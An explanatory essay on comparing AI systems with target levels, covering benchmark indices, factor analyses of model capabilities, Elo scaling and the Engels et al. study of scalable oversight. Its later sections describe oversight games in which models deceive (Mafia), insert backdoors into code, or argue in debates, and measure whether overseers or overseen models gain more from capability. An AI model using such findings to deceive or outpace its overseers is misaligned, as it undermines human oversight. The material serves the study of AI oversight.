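# Separating domain-specific skill from general capability when comparing AI systems with a target level

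## What is compared: a domain gap, a general gap and a target level

Researchers usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A typical benchmark covers one field, such as mathematics or software engineering, but researchers also combine many benchmarks into an overall score. One system may be far ahead of another in a single field but only slightly ahead overall, or ahead overall but behind in that field. This matters to anyone measuring how far a system is from a stronger model, from human experts, or from a level at which a safety policy requires new precautions.

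Two models from 2026 give an example. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, three months after Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 4.8 stands at 160 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156. The individual scores in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* are much further apart, and in both directions:

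| Benchmark | Field | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Software engineering | 66% | 9% | +57 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 56% | 27% | +29 |
| Chess Puzzles | Games | 52% | 51% | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 94% | −3 |
| SimpleQA Verified | World knowledge | 53% | 74% | −21 |

Other pairs of models show the same split. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model has an ECI of 152, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, but solves 5% of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, compared with GPT-5 Pro's 20%. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, that later OpenAI model has a higher ECI than Opus 4.5 (155 to 152) but a lower score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (74% to 77%). The pattern continues in newer models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*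 puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark (69.9% to 61.2%) and behind it on business workflows (51.4% to 53.9%). Chance probably explains some of these splits, but it is a poor explanation for a lean that persists for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude lean toward software engineering and away from mathematics, although the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to within a point by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

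### Two gaps and three kinds of target

*Domain skill* is how well a system performs on tasks from one field. *General capability* is what a system's scores across many unlike tasks have in common. Neither has a sharp boundary, because a field contains many different tasks. For example, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scores GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding index, 62 to 55, but Astra scores lower on DeepSWE, one of the tests in that index, 68% to 72%.

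Write $d$ for a position on a scale that uses only one field's tasks, and $g$ for a position on a scale that uses many fields. The *domain gap* and the *general gap* between a system and its target are then

$$\Delta_{\text{domain}} = d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{system}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{general}} = g_{\text{target}} - g_{\text{system}}.$$

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of symbols for the distances between a weaker model (the overseer) and the stronger model it supervises (the overseen model). Each model in the experiments has one rating as overseer and another as overseen model. The paper's domain gap therefore compares performance at two different jobs, and it can differ from zero even when a model supervises a copy of itself.

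A gap is the difference between a system's level and the *target level*, which may be that of a stronger model or a human group. For example, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. For comparison with people, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, grades its short cybersecurity tasks from "technical non-expert" to "expert", so a model's success rate at each grade gives some idea of which people it resembles in that field.

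The target may also be a threshold in a safety policy. OpenAI's policy defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach it, according to *GPT-6 Astra* in the Italian trade magazine Digitalic. Digitalic also judged Astra's general capability to be level with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is doubtful, since an overall index from Artificial Analysis scored Astra and Sol at 53 and 47, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. But neither score determines whether Astra meets the threshold, because the threshold covers only cybersecurity, so a system has a domain gap to it and, strictly, no general gap.

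### From raw scores to a latent scale

Benchmark percentages rank systems better than they measure the distance between them. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) illustrates this with a maths test. A person who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than a person who scores 4 out of 10, but it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better. Scores also bunch near 0% and 100%, where, as Epoch AI notes, a wide range of abilities produces much the same result.

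Statisticians deal with this by inferring a *latent scale*, on which systems have abilities and tests have difficulties. Nobody observes either quantity. A fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. The form in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a common one:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the system's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha$ sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. With $\alpha = 1$, a system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Systems one, two and three units above the difficulty score 73%, 88% and 95%, so each additional unit of ability adds fewer percentage points than the last (23, 15 and then 7).

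On a steep benchmark, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score, so a four-point lead in general capability could in principle explain the table's 66% against 9% on MirrorCode. But no positive slope can make the weaker system score higher, so its 74% to 53% lead on SimpleQA Verified must come from measurement noise or from some ability that the single scale leaves out.

How much a single scale leaves out depends on how strongly test scores are correlated. A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the systems that do well on one test also do well on another. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across systems, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Suppose two tests have equal spread and a correlation of 0.8. The first component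 is then their average, which accounts for 90% of the total variation, and the second is their difference, which accounts for 10%. *Factor analysis* instead assumes that each score is a multiple of a hidden shared factor plus a part specific to that test. For the same two tests, with equal weights, the shared factor accounts for 80% of the variation. When one such factor accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a *general factor*. Lewis observes that AI benchmarks, like tests of human cognition, tend to correlate positively, which is why a single axis fits them fairly well. Still, two systems in the two-test example can have the same average but differ widely on the second component, and a scale based on the average would miss the entire difference between them.

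### Elo ratings and a 400-point example

When systems play against each other, wins and losses can take the place of test scores. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives every player a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives a probability of winning:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{own}})/400}}$$

The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are chess conventions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that the underlying scale of playing strength is logarithmic, with 400 points corresponding to ten times the strength and about 120 points to twice the strength.

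Suppose two systems are 400 points apart in general capability and meet in a game that draws on one field. The weaker system's chances depend on the domain gap:

| General gap | Domain gap | Calculation | Weaker system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9.1% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 / (1 + 3.16) | 24% |
| 400 | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |

The general gap is the same in every row and is not used in the calculation. It helps to predict the result only when combined with a rule that converts it into a domain gap. Engels and colleagues propose such a rule, a curve that links general ratings to ratings in a particular game. From their fitted curves, they calculate that oversight across a general gap of 400 points, in a scheme that may bridge the gap in several steps, would succeed 9.4% of the time in a simulated wargame and 51.7% of the time in a debate in front of a judge.

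A result in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) illustrates the size of a 400-point gap. If a system only makes independent attempts and keeps the best, ten times the computing power adds exactly 400 points. When one system submits the best of ten attempts and an identical system submits a single attempt, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first system therefore wins ten times in eleven, and its opponent wins one time in eleven, which is the 9.1% in the top row.

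### The problem of units

Subtracting one gap from the other, for instance to report that a system is 200 points closer to its target in programming than in general, makes sense only if a point means the same thing on both scales. Two scales can both be called "Elo" without meeting this condition. In one experiment, Engels and colleagues took their general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point lead there means that voters prefer the stronger model about ten times for every vote the other way, whereas in a game it means ten wins for every loss. The difference between the two gaps therefore has no meaningful unit, though their ratio may still be useful as a kind of exchange rate between the scales.

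Luck makes this worse, and Lewis points out that it plays a larger part in poker and backgammon than in chess. When a game involves a lot of luck, ratings are close together even if the players differ widely in skill. So a domain gap of 200 next to a general gap of 400 could mean that the weaker system has unusual talent in the domain, or only that luck strongly affects the game's results.

One remedy is to use a shared unit from the start. For its domain-specific values, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the model's ability, using benchmarks from one field. Cybersecurity needs a separate fit because the general index contains almost no tests of it. If a model has a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155, it does as well on maths benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. If its target were 165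 on both scales, the domain gap would be 5 and the general gap 10, and the difference of 5 would be meaningful because both gaps are in the same unit. However, Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the general index's overall pace, so these values cannot be used to show that mathematics has advanced faster than software engineering over the years.

Calendar time could also serve as a shared unit. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models is a general gap. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performs about as well as the most capable models from four months earlier, which is a domain gap in the same unit. The match doesn't mean much, because one figure is an average over many releases and the other concerns a single model. The amount of progress in a month also varies, and is larger when the leading developers are moving quickly.

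Even on one scale, the unit is partly a modelling choice. Some choices are harmless. Adding a constant to every Elo rating changes no prediction, so researchers can set zero anywhere, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) sets it at the rating of a player that acts at random. The ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 under an earlier convention. Changing the convention multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it does not change their relative sizes.

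The shape of the curve relating ability to score is a more serious issue. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equality comes from assuming a logistic curve, and that other curves can fit the benchmark data equally well. The choice of curve matters little for long-term progress, as Lewis concedes, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. It matters more for the distance between two neighbouring models, which is often what a comparison with a target level measures.

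The choice of tests can also change a gap, even when the systems stay the same. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its overall index twice within about a week. TRT Haber reported that Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the revisions and by 57 to 55 after the first, and that the two tied at 53 after the second.

There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first is that a single general score carries most of the information that matters. The second is that domain skill rises with general capability at a rate researchers can measure in each field. The third is that each domain should have its own scale, and the fourth is that skill scores don't measure intelligence at all. These views differ on whether training in one domain raises ability in others, whether a model can be placed on the same scale as a human or policy target, and which gap an experiment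 on supervising stronger models should control.

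## The case for a single general score

Supporters of a single score point out that benchmarks on very different subjects rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models but not the gaps between their scores. Across 17 benchmarks (15 according to another passage in Epoch AI's write-up), the median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two from different categories. The write-up swaps these last two numbers at one point, but the figures given here match Epoch AI's newsletter.

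A ranking of models on one mathematics test predicts their ranking in coding almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another mathematics test. If one underlying ability produces most of this agreement, the gap between two models in general ability should predict their gap in any particular domain. Evaluators could then estimate how far a system is from its target in biology, for example, without building a biology scale.

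### What factor studies find

Correlations between pairs of tests don't show how many abilities lie behind them, so several groups have used factor analysis. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied GPT-3 and its contemporaries and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took a much larger set of models from the Hugging Face website, removed near-duplicates, and found a strong general factor with a weaker one for knowledge and reading beneath it.

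Two more analyses include newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled scores for 39 models, mainly from developers' own reports. Only 19 of those models had results on all five of the paper's core benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
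|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors, together 82% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with 66%, plus one narrower factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | One component with 90% |

Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor in humans usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores, so the figures for language models are high by comparison. Part of the difference between 75% and 90% probably comes from the use of different methods. Principal component analysis counts some of each test's own variation toward the first component, which is why the two-test example in the previous section gave 90% by that method and 80% by factor analysis.

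### Why the number of factors differs

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between Burnell and colleagues' results and those of the three later studies. Four of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks measured core language modelling, mostly how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Instruction tuning, extra training that makes a model follow requests, correlated with higher scores on their reasoning factor (0.44) and lower scores on their language-modelling factor (−0.50). A sample that mixes tuned and untuned models will therefore show at least two factors if the tests include next-word prediction. The three later studies left such tasks out.

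Ilić and Gignac, on the other hand, concede that their narrow selection of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of their twelve tests consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Their two history tests correlate at 0.97, and they had no tests of spatial ability. A general factor also might not capture performance on some tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual pattern puzzles of the kind found in human intelligence tests, and the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, although ten models are too few to put much weight on this.

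The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. Many researchers use *parallel analysis*, which shuffles the scores at random many times and keeps only the factors larger than those in the shuffled data. Haznitrama and colleagues kept one factor by this rule. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation in a different dataset, but parallel analysis allowed up to three factors there. Small samples make extra factors harder to detect. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, a second component had to account for about 30% of the variation to pass the test with 19 models, and about 36% with seven.

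One factor may not be enough even when the rule gives one. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index where they required 0.95. The model they had planned, with four abilities under a general one, also failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model they accepted had the general factor, the narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. Their result therefore supports the claim that one factor dominates, but counts against the stronger claim that it is the only one.

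The three factors Burnell and colleagues found are also a weaker counterexample than they first appear. The factors are positively correlated (between 0.22 and 0.51), and the average correlation between tasks is 0.56, so a general factor could sit above them, as in standard theories of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample was small for 27 tasks and that the fit was poor.

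Krakauer argues that the general component hides trade-offs between skills, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes it, and the ten average −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce an average close to this. If five tests have equal weight in a component, the remainders after subtracting it must sum to zero for each model, so a model above zero on one test must be below zero on at least one other. If the remainders also have equal spreads, their average correlation must be −1/4. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. The hard-reasoning benchmarks MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at +0.59, and a benchmark of school arithmetic still correlates with one of short programming tasks at +0.53. These look like real, smaller groupings beneath the general component.

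### How the general index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea of one common ability by giving each model a single score. It starts from a mostly empty table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the cells. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

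The formula is the logistic curve from the previous section, with labels for the model $m$ and the benchmark $b$. Its main assumption is that a model's ability $C_m$ doesn't depend on the benchmark, so it is the same on a chess benchmark as on a biology benchmark. Likewise, a benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ are the same for every model. Epoch AI compares this with chess, where both players and puzzles can have Elo ratings.

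The slope converts a gap in general capability into a gap in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks, slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (abstract grid puzzles, slope 0.21). A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. A ten-point gap in ECI therefore predicts a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

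To see how the index compares models that have never taken the same test, suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. Solving the formula for ability gives

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln \frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}},$$

so a score of 50% puts a model exactly at the test's difficulty, 73% puts it 10 points above, 88% puts it 20 points above, and 27% puts it 10 points below. Let model A have an ability of 120.

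| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 120 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 140 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 160 |

A's score sets the difficulty of the easy test at 120. B is 20 points above the easy test, at 140, and 10 points below the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 150. C is 10 points above the hard test, at 160. A and C are 40 points apart. Neither test could have measured this distance well by itself, since C would score about 98% on the easy test and A about 5% on the hard one.

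This chain depends entirely on B. Suppose the hard test is a mathematics test and B is unusually good at mathematics, so that it performs there like a model of 145. The hard test's true difficulty is then 155 and C's true ability is 165, but the procedure still puts C at 160. When many models link two benchmarks, such errors tend to cancel, unless most of the models have errors in the same direction.

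The real calculation estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues searched for the values that minimised the squared errors between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method that gives each model a range of plausible values and allows for more noise in scores around 50% than in those near 0% or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores outside that range provide little information about its ability. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a steady rise in the index over the years isn't built into the method.

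The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that the benchmark scores it combines are a fair sample of what each model can do. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results and may train with particular benchmarks in mind, which is partly why it runs some tests itself. It also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities. They chose one for simplicity, to see how well it would work.

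### What a general score can predict

A single general score predicts benchmark results fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicts with the scores models actually obtained. On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% for those with more than 25. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

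A harder test is to predict something outside the table. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' *time horizons*, meaning how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it at a given success rate. Most of its tasks involve software. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from general ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. General ability accounted for 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks used in place of the general score accounted for a median of 62%, across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models.

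Perhaps the best practical argument for a general score is that pooling dozens of benchmarks averages out many of their individual quirks and errors. Even someone who cares about only one field may find a broad score more useful than a single test from that field, especially if the test is short or nearly saturated.

Other researchers have used a general component to forecast specific abilities. *Scaling laws* describe how large models usually improve in a regular way as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and computing power. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use measured ability instead of size to predict performance. The method reduces benchmark scores to a few principal components, then fits a curve from those components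 to performance on a new task.

Kearns tested this approach on 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. He agrees that benchmark scores contain information about unseen tasks but thinks principal components are a poor way to extract it, because the method doesn't account for errors specific to one test. If a benchmark's odd instructions lower some models' scores, the components treat the drop as a difference in ability. His alternative allows model size to influence a set of hidden abilities and gives each test its own error term. It predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the principal components did.

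A general component can also help check other measurements. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) correlated models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found that many of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. On such a benchmark, a new model's higher score is weak evidence of progress in safety, since a more capable model would have scored higher anyway. A low correlation shows only that the benchmark measures something else, which could be safety or noise.

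### Models released years apart

The main objection to all this evidence concerns the choice of models. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, so a sample that covers many years will show high correlations between any two skills that have both improved, even if the skills have nothing to do with each other. In this made-up example, each cell gives a model's score in mathematics and then in translation:

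| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10, 10 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 20 | 0 |
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0 |
| 2025 | 70, 70 | 70, 80 | 80, 70 | 80, 80 | 0 |
| All years | | | | | 0.96 |

Within any year, a model's mathematics score does not help predict its translation score. Across all twelve models, however, the two scores have a correlation of 0.96, and the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variation. A researcher with only the pooled data would find a nearly perfect general factor.

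Epoch AI raises the same problem with its own correlations. Its data on METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Ho and colleagues' 85% has the same weakness because they held out models at random. The held-out models came from the same years as the rest, so a prediction from release date alone might also have done well.

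Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the amount by which each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in a benchmark's scores, so the objection has a solid basis. But the general component remained after this correction, though its share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks also remained positive, averaging 0.71. In the made-up example, the same procedure would have reduced the correlation to zero. The correction may be too strong for some purposes, since it also removes any real growth in general ability over time.

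Krakauer also looked at models from narrower periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the decline to developers specialising in different skills. That may be right, but the first period is about twice as long as the second, and scores on MATH were rising by about 34 points a year, so some of the 92% could still come from the passage of time. With only seven models, the first component of shuffled scores can also account for up to about 58% of the variation by chance. Both results are clearly above this level, but the difference between them is hard to interpret. After September 2024, Krakauer had only four models with complete scores on a smaller set of benchmarks, too few for any test.

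Ilić and Gignac's sample is larger and spans much less time. They drew their 591 models from a pool of 2,415, and the middle half of that pool was uploaded to Hugging Face within about 100 days. An upload date only roughly indicates when a model was trained, but a trend over many years can hardly explain an average correlation of 0.73 in this sample.

Size could explain some of it, though. Their models ranged from a few hundred million parameters to more than 80 billion, and larger models tend to do better on everything, as do newer ones. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies like this one is largely a stand-in for size, and the dominant factor in his own data disappeared once he included size in the analysis. Ilić and Gignac's figures suggest a more moderate conclusion. Size correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, so it accounts for roughly a third of the differences in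 the factor, and other causes, such as better data or training methods, account for the rest.

For prediction, it doesn't matter much whether the general factor comes from size, date or something deeper, as long as the two models being compared differ in that respect. What matters more is how far apart they are. Suppose that general ability and skill in some domain have a correlation of $r$ across a large set of models, that both follow a normal distribution, and that one model leads another by $\Delta$ standard deviations in general ability. The chance that the model that is weaker overall is nevertheless ahead in the domain is

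$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1 - r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| General gap (standard deviations) | Chance of reversal, $r = 0.9$ | Chance of reversal, $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 7% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 44% |

Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. The value of 0.7 is closer to the correlation between benchmarks from different categories. With either value, a system that leads by two standard deviations in general capability also leads in most domains, while a lead of 0.2 standard deviations barely predicts which system is ahead in a given domain.

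Claude Opus 4.8 is 30 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, but only four points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single score is a good guide to the first comparison in almost any field. It is a weaker guide to the second, where Gemini led by 21 percentage points on a benchmark of world knowledge despite its lower ECI score. The case for a single score is therefore strongest when the target is a generation or more ahead of a system, and it weakens as the system approaches the target.

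## The case that domain skill follows general capability at a measurable rate

A general score is least useful for comparing systems with similar scores. One response is to keep the score but measure how much performance on each task changes with each additional point. A system with a 200-point lead might win most contests of one kind but have no advantage in another, and researchers can measure this by testing models at many levels of general capability.

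Engels and colleagues develop this idea for games in which one model oversees another. They claim that a model's skill at a game is a function of its general capability, which they call "general intelligence", and that the function differs by game and by role. If they are right, evaluators could measure each function once, with existing models, and then estimate a new model's domain skill from its general score.

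### The three-part curve

The proposed function has three phases. Below some minimum level of general capability, a model can't do the task, and small improvements make no difference. The paper's example is a toddler, who never wins at chess. Above the minimum, skill rises with general capability. Eventually the task offers nothing more to gain: two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is far more capable in general. In symbols,

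$$E_d(g) = E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,\big[\min(\max(g,\, g_1),\, g_2) - g_1\big]$$

Here $g$ is a model's general Elo rating and $E_d$ is its domain Elo rating. Domain skill rises only between the general levels $g_1$ and $g_2$, so the bracket includes only the part of $g$ that lies between them. The domain rating is $E_{\text{low}}$ below $g_1$ and $E_{\text{high}}$ above $g_2$. The slope $\alpha = (E_{\text{high}} - E_{\text{low}})/(g_2 - g_1)$ is the number of domain points a model gains per general point between those levels. Engels and colleagues call the curve a "Double ReLU" because it is the difference between two copies of the ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. They acknowledge that the straight middle section is a simplification.

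Suppose a system has a general rating of 1200 and its target has 1400. The 200-point general gap can then produce very different domain gaps (the tasks are made up):

| Task | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $\alpha$ | System, above lower plateau | Target, above lower plateau | Domain gap | System wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple puzzle game | 900 | 1100 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| Card game | 1000 | 1600 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 36% |
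| Strategy game | 1100 | 1500 | 1.5 | 150 | 450 | 300 | 15% |

Both players have already mastered the puzzle game, so the target's extra general capability gives it no advantage there. Part of a general gap can also fall in a range where domain skill doesn't change. If the strategy game's minimum level were 1300 instead of 1100, with the same slope, only half of the 200-point general gap would affect skill at the game, and the domain gap would be 150.

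Because Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, a straight line of slope $\alpha$ relating domain rating to general rating means that domain strength is proportional to general strength raised to the power $\alpha$. Multiplying general strength by 10 multiplies domain strength by about 3 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and by about 32 if $\alpha$ is 1.5.

Oversight games have two unequal roles, so each game needs two curves. If the overseer's curve has slope $m_G$ and the overseen model's has slope $m_H$, and both models improve by $\Delta$ general points, the overseer's advantage changes by $(m_G - m_H)\Delta$. With slopes of 1 and 0.5, an improvement of 200 points on both sides gives the overseer another 100 points, enough to turn an even contest into one it wins 64% of the time. With the slopes swapped, its chance falls to 36%. The comparison of slopes therefore indicates whether general progress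 helps overseers more than the models they oversee. (The slopes are also inputs to the calculation for oversight in several steps.)

### From win rates to slopes

To estimate the curves, Engels and colleagues had models play both roles against each other and recorded how often each overseer won. Fourteen models give up to 196 pairings, including each model against itself. The researchers then looked for the ratings that made these results most probable, by maximising

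$$\sum_{i,j} \Big[\hat{p}_{ij} \ln p_{ij} + (1 - \hat{p}_{ij}) \ln (1 - p_{ij})\Big],$$

where $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the share of games that overseer $i$ actually won against model $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share the Elo formula predicts from their ratings. An overseer that wins 64% of its games against a model should be about 100 points above it. Different pairings usually imply slightly different ratings, and the fit finds the best compromise. Each model ends up with two ratings for each game, one per role. To see how much the ratings depend on chance, the researchers used bootstrapping: they repeated the fit on randomly resampled results, 200 times in all, and used the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

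Chatbot Arena ratings served as the measure of general capability, and ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. This 274-point gap means that, excluding ties, voters prefer ChatGPT-4o nearly five times for every time they prefer Llama 3.2 3B.

The last step is to draw a line through each game's points. A given set of models may show no plateau, one, or both, so the researchers compared four shapes: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full curve. More flexible shapes always fit at least as well, so they used the *Akaike information criterion*,

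$$\text{AIC} = 2(k - \ln \hat{L}),$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable quantities (two for a straight line, four for the full curve) and $\hat{L}$ is the probability of the data under the best fit. The shape with the lowest value wins. A plateau therefore has to make the data at least $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable to justify one more adjustable quantity. That is a low bar for fourteen points. A common correction for small samples would raise it to about 5 for the first plateau and 7.5 for the second.

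Evidence from another field supports using Elo to measure domain skill. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* trained agents by trial and error in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and tried to predict the results of larger training runs. Elo ratings were much more predictable than the agents' average scores. But the study related skill to computing power within one training method, and models from several developers differ in more ways than that.

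### Which role gains more

Engels and colleagues first tried the curve on a counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by making the count 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the first player can add enough to make the two moves total five. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other.

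The ratings showed all three phases. The top models had found the winning strategy, and their programs did better moving first than moving second, as expected. The weaker models fitted the curve less well, which the researchers suggest may be due to the Arena ratings. The game is a good but easy check that the method can find plateaus. Plateaus were almost certain because a program that doesn't run loses automatically and no program can improve on perfect play.

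Mafia is closer to real oversight. One player is secretly the Mafia and kills a villager each night, while the five villagers try to identify that player and vote them out during the day. Ratings rose roughly linearly with general capability for both roles, but more steeply for the villagers, so general capability helped models detect deception more than it helped them deceive.

In the debate game, the overseen model plays two debaters who argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The overseer plays the judge, who reads the transcript and picks an answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the flat debater ratings, since a stronger debater faces an equally strong opponent. Two other question sets gave similar results. On BoolQ,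 a set of yes-or-no questions, judge and debater ratings were both mostly flat. Each set contributed only 20 questions.

Of the other two games, Backdoor Code gave the larger gains to the overseen model and Wargames gave them to the overseer.

The debate game's design comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which found some evidence that judges become more accurate when the debaters are more capable. If so, a debater's rating, as defined here, would fall as its general capability rose. The three-part curve can't represent a falling rating because it requires a positive slope.

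A later experiment also raises doubts about what the judges' slope measures. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Humans corrected their judgments after the debate, but weaker AI models did not. Engels and colleagues rated judges only on their final verdicts, so some of the rise in judges' ratings in their debate game could come from stronger judges already knowing more of the answers. That knowledge would help little on questions that only the debaters can answer.

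### Chatbot Arena as a general measure

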